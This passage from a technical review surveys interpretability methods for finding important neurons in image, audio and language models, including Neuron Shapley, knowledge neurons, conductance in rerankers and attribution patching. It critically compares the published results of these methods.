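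It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary ablation tests. Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for interventions in language models that succeed through activity outside the normal range of individual units. At most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models depended on such activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one task, with an intervention method that searches for the most effective change. Liu found that optimising an intervention steers it towards hidden pathways. Setting a neuron to zero involves no such search, so the 30% may overstate the risk for ordinary ablation.

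### Class selectivity is a poor substitute

A simpler way to find neurons for a class is to look for those that respond mostly to that class. The class selectivity index compares a neuron's mean activation on its favourite class, μ_max, with its mean on all other classes, μ_other:

(μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other).

A channel with a mean of 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has an index of 0.5. The index doesn't depend on the layers above the neuron, so a neuron that responds only to cats has an index of 1 even if all its outgoing weights are zero.

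*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) used ablation to test whether a unit's selectivity predicts its importance, and found that it does so poorly. More selective units tended to be less important in early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit barely affects average accuracy, but found that it can severely reduce accuracy on particular classes. For example, removing a unit that responds to beds greatly reduced accuracy on bed-related classes. A test of how well a method ranks neurons for a class should therefore measure the loss of accuracy on that class.

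Amjad and colleagues found that mixing layers can also hide the relationship between how informative a neuron is and how important it is. They ranked neurons by how much information their activations carry about the class. When they ranked both hidden layers of an MNIST network together, informative neurons seemed no more important than others, or even less so. But within a single layer of a ReLU network, removing informative neurons generally did more damage than removing uninformative ones. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. It arose because neurons in the second layer were individually more informative but also more redundant, so the joint ranking put many dispensable neurons at the top.

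The relationship within layers was weak in networks with sigmoid activations or batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied ResNet-50, which uses batch normalisation. Removing the most selective channels did less damage than removing random ones in the early and middle modules, but more damage in the last module.

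Ablation can't show whether a network needed to develop selective neurons. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalising selectivity during training, and the networks did not need it. Selectivity can therefore help describe what a neuron responds to, but it isn't reliable evidence that the network depends on the neuron.

### Randomising the network

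Another kind of test changes the network's weights instead of its activations. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaces trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time or cumulatively, and compares the attributions before and after. Attributions that stay the same can't reflect what the network has learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this check necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be uninformative.

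Most of these checks concern input attributions. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) compared a trained weather model with versions with random weights, and reports that Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did well. For image classifiers, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) reports that Integrated Gradients fails a cumulative test with absolute scores but passes with signed ones. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) comes closer to hidden neurons, though it checks concepts rather than a ranking of neurons. It found that concepts extracted from the activations of a ResNet-50 with random weights were drastically different from those of trained models.

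The test needs some adjustment for neuron rankings. If we randomise the whole network, the neurons no longer detect what they did before, so even a ranking by activation would change and pass the test. Randomising only the layers above the chosen one is more informative. The activations then stay the same, so a ranking by activation doesn't change and correctly fails the test.

However, the unchanged activations can make gradient × activation look worse than it is. Suppose half the neurons in a layer are inactive on an image, and randomising the upper layers gives the active neurons gradients unrelated to their original ones. The inactive neurons still score zero, so they tie for last place when neurons are ranked by absolute score, both before and after randomisation. This alone gives the two rankings a correlation of about 0.86. With signed scores, the zeros fall in the middle, and the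 expected correlation is zero if positive and negative gradients are equally common. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes the same general problem for pixel maps, where activation scales that survive randomisation can keep the similarity deceptively high. A check on neuron rankings should therefore use signed scores or compare only the active neurons.

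## Methods built for neurons, in image and language models

The effect of switching off a neuron depends on which other neurons are still working. Neuron Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2020, averages over many such combinations by giving each neuron a Shapley value for the network's performance. V(S) is the network's performance when only the neurons in a set S work normally, while the others have a fixed output and so carry no information about the image. The value of neuron j is

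φ_j = the average of V(S ∪ {j}) − V(S),

where S contains the neurons switched on before j, and the average covers all possible orders.

Neuron Shapley measures performance on a whole set of images, so the researcher doesn't have to add up scores from separate images afterwards. To rank neurons for "cat", the performance measure V can be the accuracy on cat images. If V is the mean logit for "cat", neuron j's Shapley value φ_j is a class mean, the average of the neuron's Shapley values on the individual images.

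Exact calculation is infeasible for a large network, so Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders and remove neurons one by one from the full network. To reduce computation, they stop once performance has collapsed and count the remaining neurons as contributing nothing. They also keep a confidence interval for each neuron's value. If the twentieth-largest value is about 0.01 and a neuron's interval runs from −0.001 to 0.002, that neuron is almost certainly outside the top 20, so the algorithm stops sampling it.

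Ghorbani and Zou report that removing the 30 filters with the highest values effectively destroys Inception-v3's accuracy on ImageNet, and that their method finds important filters better than common activation-based approaches. They also used other choices of V to find filters responsible for biased face recognition or for vulnerability to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image that cause errors.

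The drawback of Neuron Shapley is the amount of computation it needs. For the example layer and 100 images, removing all 12,288 neurons one at a time in a single random order takes about 1.2 million forward passes. Stopping after 500 removals would reduce this to 50,000, but a reliable estimate needs many orders. Gradient × activation needs 100 forward and 100 backward passes in total. Neuron Shapley is much more practical for the layer's 12 channels, where one order takes 1,200 forward passes.

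### Selecting neurons by when they are active

Selectors based on activations take much less compute, since they need only forward passes. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) used one in *What Do Neurons Listen To?* to find class-specific neurons in an audio model with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. For each neuron, they computed the share of clips in each sound class on which its activation was above zero, divided these shares by their sum, and took the entropy of the result. Low entropy means the neuron is active mainly for a few classes.

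If a neuron is active on 90% of dog clips and 10% of the clips in each of three other classes, its normalised shares are 0.75 for dogs and 0.083 for each other class, which gives an entropy of 0.84 (using natural logarithms). A neuron equally active for all four classes has an entropy of 1.39. A neuron that is active on 0.9% of dog clips and 0.1% of the others also scores 0.84, so Kawamura and colleagues first discard the 5% of neurons that activate least. They then keep the 1% or 2% with the lowest entropy and apply a cut-off to the activation shares to match neurons with classes. Because the entropy cut-off is relative, the procedure would find "class-specific" neurons even in a model where none is very selective.

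They set two small groups of neurons to zero and compared the results with zeroing equal numbers of random neurons. In a dataset of acted emotions, switching off the 22 neurons shared by "anger" and "happiness" lowered the accuracy for those two classes, while switching off random neurons had smaller and more scattered effects. In a music dataset, switching off the 26 neurons shared by "classical" and "jazz" instead improved the accuracy for "country" and "pop", and switching off random neurons had no effect. Both selected groups therefore affect the classifier, but only the emotion group clearly supports its own classes. This fits the weak link between selectivity and importance in image networks, since the entropy doesn't depend on anything above the neuron.

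### Knowledge neurons

To find neurons in language models, researchers mainly use gradient scores and compare them with other methods. Most of these models are transformers. A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which are small networks that process each token separately. "Neuron" usually means a unit in the hidden layer of an MLP block.

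Dai and colleagues set the pattern in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), which looks for the neurons behind a single fact, such as which country Paris is the capital of. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write several prompts that ask for the same fact in different words.
2. For each prompt, scale a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value, and integrate the gradient of the correct answer's probability along the way.
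3. Keep the neurons with high scores on that prompt.
4. Keep only the neurons that many of the prompts share.

This method uses a fact in place of the class and prompts in place of the images. But the last step counts prompts instead of adding up scores, so a neuron with a very high score on only one prompt doesn't qualify. This removes neurons that respond to a particular wording.

The path in step 2 differs from the paths in Integrated Gradients and conductance because only one neuron moves. Let P(a) be the probability of the correct answer when neuron j has activation a and the other neurons in its layer keep their values. Then

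score_j = h_j · ∫₀¹ P′(αh_j) dα = P(h_j) − P(0).

With enough steps, the score equals the drop in probability when we set the neuron to zero. A single forward pass with the neuron set to zero would give the same number without gradients.

The integral saves time only if a program scales many neurons together, since each backward pass then gives the gradients for all of them. This amounts to straight-line Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero for every activation, and the scores can differ from those found by scaling each neuron alone. In the small network at x = 1, scaling h1 or h2 alone never changes the output, so both score 0, but scaling them together gives each a score of 1/2.

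Researchers usually confirm knowledge neurons by setting them to zero and checking that the probability of the answer falls. If they scored each neuron separately, the equation makes a fall almost certain on the prompts used for scoring. The check is more informative on new prompts, with groups of neurons, or on unrelated facts, whose probabilities should not change.

### "Good" and "bad" neurons

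*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) extends the procedure from facts to tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a text. Its method, NeuronLLM, uses multiple-choice questions to look for "good" neurons, which support correct answers, and "bad" neurons, which work against them.

NeuronLLM uses the same integral, with 16 steps, but its target is the probability of the correct option relative to the other three options, not the whole vocabulary. A neuron that makes the model more likely to answer with any of the four letters can score close to zero, because comparing the options removes effects they share, as log-odds do for image classes.

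To reduce the influence of lucky guesses, Li and colleagues ask each question three times with the options in different orders and add up the scores. They discard any neuron that is among the 5,000 highest-scoring for one question and the 5,000 lowest-scoring for another. This filter would remove a neuron like R in the earlier example, whose score kept changing sign. They then add up each remaining neuron's scores across the task and label the top 100 neurons good and the bottom 100 bad.

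They used five questions per task to find the neurons and 100 others to test them. To harm performance, they set good neurons to zero and doubled the activations of bad ones, changing 100 neurons in all. The table shows the average relative fall in accuracy across four tasks. A dash means that accuracy rose on average, or that the intervention failed for at least one task and the paper gives no average.

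| Neurons changed | LLaMA 2-7B | Baichuan 2-7B | LLaMA 2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronLLM, good and bad | 51.4% | 54.2% | 33.0% |
| NeuronLLM, good only | 42.1% | 46.0% | 22.8% |
| Truth Neurons | 34.6% | 16.3% | 4.6% |
| QRNCA | 30.3% | 18.7% | 4.0% |
| Knowledge neurons | 12.8% | 23.7% | 5.4% |
| Highest activation | – | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Random | – | – | 0.4% |

All the methods above the table's last two rows use integrated gradients. The recent methods Truth Neurons and QRNCA are designed to find only supportive neurons, and they differ from NeuronLLM mainly in which output they explain and how they filter and combine scores. These choices evidently matter a lot. Ranking neurons by activation is no better than choosing them at random.

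QRNCA and the knowledge-neuron method score neurons on individual examples in similar ways, but QRNCA adds each neuron's scores across examples, while the knowledge-neuron method counts how often a neuron ranks highly. Adding worked better in LLaMA 2-7B, and counting worked slightly better in the other two models.

The comparison between the first two rows is less informative than it looks because Li and colleagues reported the best result from eleven mixtures for the combined intervention. These ranged from all bad neurons to all good neurons in steps of 10%, so the combined result can't be worse than the result for good neurons alone. Changing only the bad neurons lowered accuracy by 44.6%, 28.9% and 26.0%, which is better evidence that they matter.

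Improving performance was harder than damaging it. Doubling good neurons and silencing bad ones produced relative accuracy gains of 16.7%, 22.8% and 9.2%. Li and colleagues also found that a neuron can help with one task and hinder another, so a neuron is "good" or "bad" only in relation to a particular task.

### When removing the top neurons helps

Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, remove high-scoring neurons to improve a model. They suspect that some of these neurons encode shortcuts, such as a link between a keyword and an answer, that worked on earlier data but not on the new task.

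They integrate over a neuron's weight instead of its activation, raising the weight from zero to its full value, and average the scores over ten questions. The output is the model's largest logit, whether or not that answer is right. A high score therefore means the neuron supports the model's prediction, which lowers accuracy when the prediction is wrong.

The scores alone can't distinguish useful neurons from harmful ones, so Ali and colleagues use trial and error. They remove between 5% and 40% of the highest-scoring neurons in one layer at a time and keep the version with the best accuracy on the same small set of questions. Measuring accuracy requires correct answers, which aren't needed to score the neurons.

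| Model and task | Original | Random neurons removed | High-scoring neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B-Chat, yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 70.5% | 70.5% | 78.1% |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B, exam questions (MMLU) | 63.5% | 63.5% | 66.8% |
| Mistral-7B, two-way sentiment (SST2) | 88.0% | 87.9% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, five-way sentiment (SST5) | 42.5% | 42.5% | 52.9% |

The gains show that the selected neurons affect these tasks, but not that Integrated Gradients was necessary to find them. The only other selection method tested was random choice. Ranking neurons by gradient × activation or by activation, with the same search over layers and percentages, would be a stronger comparison.

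Scoring took 3.7 to 4.7 seconds per question. For LLaMA 3.1-8B, that covers 458,752 neurons at about 98,000 per second. Running a separate path for each neuron would take far longer, so the program presumably scales many neurons together, which would make the scores different from single-neuron effects. The timing also excludes the search, which tests 256 pruned versions of the model, one for each combination of 32 layers and eight percentages.

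### One backward pass per example

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, wanted to score every neuron in models with up to 20 billion parameters, and found that integration required too much compute. They instead used gradient × activation, with the probability of the correct answer as the output, and averaged the signed scores over a task's training examples. This is an ordinary class mean with the task in place of the class. They scored units in the attention layers as well as in MLP blocks.

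They ranked neurons for seven tasks in seven models. Three tasks concern law, and the others cover mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. Setting the top 0.5% of neurons to zero usually reduced accuracy on the task to almost nothing. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 0% on Chinese legal questions and from 80.1% to 0.8% on school mathematics. Setting the same number of random neurons to zero left accuracy at 59.9% and 74.9%, respectively.

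An accuracy of zero on multiple-choice questions is suspicious. One of the tasks, PIQA, offers two answers per question, so guessing would give about 50%. A model that scores 0% has probably stopped giving usable answers, which doesn't show that it has lost the relevant knowledge. The original models sometimes had the same problem, as when Gemma-4-E4B scored 0.8% on PIQA before any intervention.

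The random controls support the same conclusion. Switching off random neurons raised accuracy on the Chinese legal questions from 28.5% to 51.6% for Gemma-3-12B and from 25.0% to 46.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. This is more likely to have changed the format of the answers than to have improved legal reasoning. Counting unusable answers separately from wrong ones would help to show which happened.

Onami and colleagues also checked whether the neurons were specific to a task. In four of the models, including both Qwen models, switching off one task's neurons often ruined other tasks too. In Llama-3.1-8B, 2,055 of the 5,570 selected neurons were among the top 0.5% for all seven tasks. After they removed such shared neurons, switching off a task's remaining neurons mainly affected that task. With class totals, a researcher could similarly remove neurons that rank highly for every class, which is simpler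 than subtracting scores but depends on the chosen cut-off.

### Criticisms of knowledge neurons

The results for legal reasoning are relevant to a broader objection, that the method can select neurons the model needs to produce answers in general. Such a neuron can be necessary for answering a question about Paris without storing anything about Paris. Comparing several facts or tasks can remove these neurons, as it did for Onami and colleagues, but prompts for a single fact don't allow that comparison.

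In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu and colleagues make a more fundamental objection. They argue that MLP weights store complex patterns that don't amount to knowledge, after finding that the same editing methods can change how a model handles certain grammatical patterns. Their objection is more about how to interpret the neurons than whether they affect the answer, so a researcher who only wants a ranking can accept it and drop the word "knowledge".

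*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that knowing where a model processes a fact is a poor guide to where to edit it. The experiments used causal tracing, which restores hidden activations after corrupting the input, and compared layers rather than single neurons. The localization could still be right, since recalling a fact and overwriting it are different operations, and the best place for one need not be the best place for the other. But then successful editing is weak evidence that a ranking found the right neurons.

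The location of important neurons may also depend on the task. Earlier studies of short factual prompts pointed to MLP blocks in the middle layers. Onami and colleagues found this pattern in their two Gemma models, but in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B the highest-scoring units were mostly in the attention layers. They suggest that longer and more complex inputs explain the difference. Since the pattern varied more between models than between tasks, the model's design could matter as much as the task.

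### Conductance in search rerankers

A reranker is a model that reads a search query together with a passage and judges whether the passage is relevant. In *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (IR stands for information retrieval), Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024) applied Neuron Integrated Gradients, the efficient version of conductance, to a reranker called MonoBERT. They summed each neuron's conductance over all tokens, similar to summing scores over positions to rank channels, and then averaged it over many pairs of queries and passages. They did this separately for relevant and non-relevant pairs, treating each label as a class.

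Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image, so they tested several reference inputs on 1,000 examples. A good reference should leave the model undecided between its two labels. With the original inputs, the probabilities of the two labels differed by an average of 1. Replacing every token with a padding token, which normally fills empty space, reduced the difference to 0.21, while replacing all token vectors with zeros reduced it only to 0.67. Changing the query alone left it at 1. They chose padding and reported that zeros led to the same overall conclusions but smaller effects in the ablation test.

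That test zeroed neurons and measured the fall in nDCG@10, a search score that is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results. The neurons in the table were selected using MS MARCO, the dataset on which MonoBERT was trained. LoTTE is a collection of five other datasets. The random sets contained the same number of neurons as the selected sets, from the same layers.

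| Neurons set to zero | MS MARCO, 0.1% | MS MARCO, 1% | LoTTE, 0.1% | LoTTE, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top for "relevant" | 4.9% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 9.0% |
| Top for "non-relevant" | 42.9% | 52.1% | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| Top by the average of both scores | 29.3% | 37.4% | 18.0% | 33.7% |
| Random | 0.1% | −0.1% | −0.5% | −0.9% |

The neurons for "non-relevant" are clearly important to the ranking, but the results for "relevant" neurons weren't statistically significant. Vast and colleagues also ran a test in which they removed only the neurons that rank highly on every dataset. This had much less effect, but the sets were smaller, so the test doesn't show that the shared neurons are individually less important.

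The lists for the two labels hardly overlapped, which Vast and colleagues take to indicate different signals. This is partly because the probabilities of the two labels add up to 1, so a neuron's scores for them on the same pair are exact opposites. The study used different pairs for each label, so some overlap is possible, but a neuron that pushes towards "relevant" on most inputs still can't rank highly for both.

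A follow-up by Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, removes the problem by scoring a relevant and a non-relevant passage for the same query together. It uses the sigmoid of the difference between their logits as the output, which gives one ranking per dataset. In MiniLM, the smallest of three rerankers, many of the top 1% of neurons were the same across all the datasets outside the training domain, but in two versions of MonoBERT almost none were.

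The follow-up didn't switch off the selected neurons, so a consistent list doesn't show that the neurons on it are important. In the MonoBERT models, the scores also highlighted attention to the tokens that separate the query from the passage. Other evidence suggested that these tokens carry little information about relevance and mainly absorb attention that would otherwise go elsewhere. Vast and colleagues conclude that conductance doesn't always identify the neurons that are meaningful for relevance.

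### Attribution patching

Single-neuron scores and conductance start from an input or activation that represents absence, while patching methods compare two complete inputs. For example, a clean prompt might ask for the capital of France and a corrupted prompt for the capital of Italy. In activation patching, the researcher runs the clean prompt but replaces one neuron's activation with its value from the corrupted prompt. If the model becomes less likely to answer "Paris", the neuron carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

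Activation patching takes a forward pass for every neuron. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

change in output ≈ (h_j(corrupted) − h_j(clean)) · ∂F/∂h_j, with the gradient taken on the clean prompt.

The product is the first-order score from the Saliency section, with the corrupted prompt as the reference input. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Averaging it over many pairs of prompts gives a class mean in which every example has its own reference. A corrupted prompt is often a more precise reference than zero, because a neuron that behaves the same way for any question about capitals then gets a score of zero.

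Like gradient × activation, attribution patching can miss important neurons when the output is saturated. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, then multiplying the average by the whole difference in activation. For a single neuron, this is the same formula as the expected score of Captum's `LayerGradientShap`, so EAP-IG doesn't satisfy completeness either. The method can also score edges, which are connections between parts of the model.

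Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the difference in activation but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method SpRAy used for its pixel maps. LRP's rules conserve total attribution from one layer to the next, and RelP needs only one backward pass. DeepLIFT similarly replaces gradients with multipliers.

### How stable and specific are the selected neurons?

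*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests EAP-IG and RelP on six tasks in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. A circuit is a small part of a model responsible for some behaviour. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the study selects the highest-scoring 10% of units. The task's circuit consists of the units selected for at least half of the examples, so, as with knowledge neurons, inclusion depends on how often a unit is selected rather than on its total score.

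The study does this for individual MLP neurons and for whole components (attention heads and entire MLP blocks). "Reuse" in the table is the share of an example's selection that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses when the researchers switch off its own circuit instead of another task's.

| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
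|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Components recur from example to example, but tasks share most of them, so switching off one task's circuit damages other tasks about as much as the task itself. Neurons are far more specific to a task but rarely recur. The model with the fewest neurons has 229,376, of which about 22,900 are selected for each example. At 3.9% reuse, only about 900 of these would belong to the task's circuit.

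That is still far more than chance would produce. If the selections were random, each neuron would have a 10% probability of appearing in any one of them, and practically none would appear in half of 1,000 selections.

The study also tests whether the circuits are necessary, by comparing the accuracy lost when a circuit is ablated with the accuracy lost when a random set of the same size and type is ablated. Neuron circuits passed this test on most tasks, with an average gap of about 51 points, and were more necessary than component circuits. Ablating them had little effect on a logic task, or on one that requires completing a sentence with the right name. Raising the threshold from half of the examples to 85% left the circuits nearly empty and reduced the gap to between 5 and 19 points. The main conclusions were the same with zero and mean ablation.

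Low reuse is a reason for caution when ranking neurons by class totals. It could mean that a task involves several mechanisms, as NeuCEPT assumes, that many neurons can do the same job, or that the scores are noisy. Voting can't distinguish these explanations, and it excludes any neuron that matters on only 40% of the examples, however much it contributes to them.

The choice of method also affects which neurons are found. For the same task, the neuron circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average Jaccard index (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.16. If the two sets are equally large, they share about 28% of their neurons. Two quite different lists can therefore both pass a necessity test, so passing doesn't show that a list is the only correct one.

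### Gradient scores against the alternatives

The clearest advantage of gradient scores is that they take little computation. The table compares the computation needed to score the example layer's 12,288 neurons on one input.

| Method | Approximate number of passes |
|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Conductance with 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward |
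| Activation patching or single ablations | 12,288 forward |
| Neuron Shapley, one random order without early stopping | 12,288 forward |

Gradient scores take little compute, and they also did well in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025. MIB covers four tasks and five language models. One part tests how well methods find the components and connections a model needs for a task. Attribution methods and mask optimisation, which learns through training what to keep and what to switch off, performed best on this part. In this setting, researchers can use gradient scores to save compute without giving up much accuracy.

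The other part of MIB tests methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable. The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to learn directions in a layer's activations. A direction can combine many neurons, so this method can find information that no single neuron carries. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of features without labels, did no better than the original neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* similarly found that circuits of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

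NeuCEPT's mechanisms are more like the variables in this second part than the components in the first. When the mechanisms are known, as in the networks that Vu and colleagues trained twice, a learned direction would be a useful upper limit for the comparison. A learned direction can't replace NeuCEPT on an ordinary network, because it needs labels for the mechanisms that NeuCEPT is meant to discover.

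In the second study of rerankers, Vast and colleagues made a smaller comparison between conductance and a learned method, in which they trained masks to block as much attention as possible while preserving the model's predictions. The masks and conductance scores broadly agreed on the order in which information moves between the query, the passage and the token that holds the final judgement. But the masks were hard to train for the largest model, whereas conductance needs no training.

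Gradient scores clearly outperformed activation levels and random choice in the tests by Li and colleagues. They also clearly outperformed random choice in the tests by Ali and colleagues and in the first study of rerankers. Both baselines are fairly easy to beat. The language-model studies rarely compare gradient × activation with an integrated score on the same neurons, although the integrated score can take 16 to 100 times as much computation. Onami and colleagues chose gradient × activation for its speed and got large effects, but they didn't measure what integration would have added.
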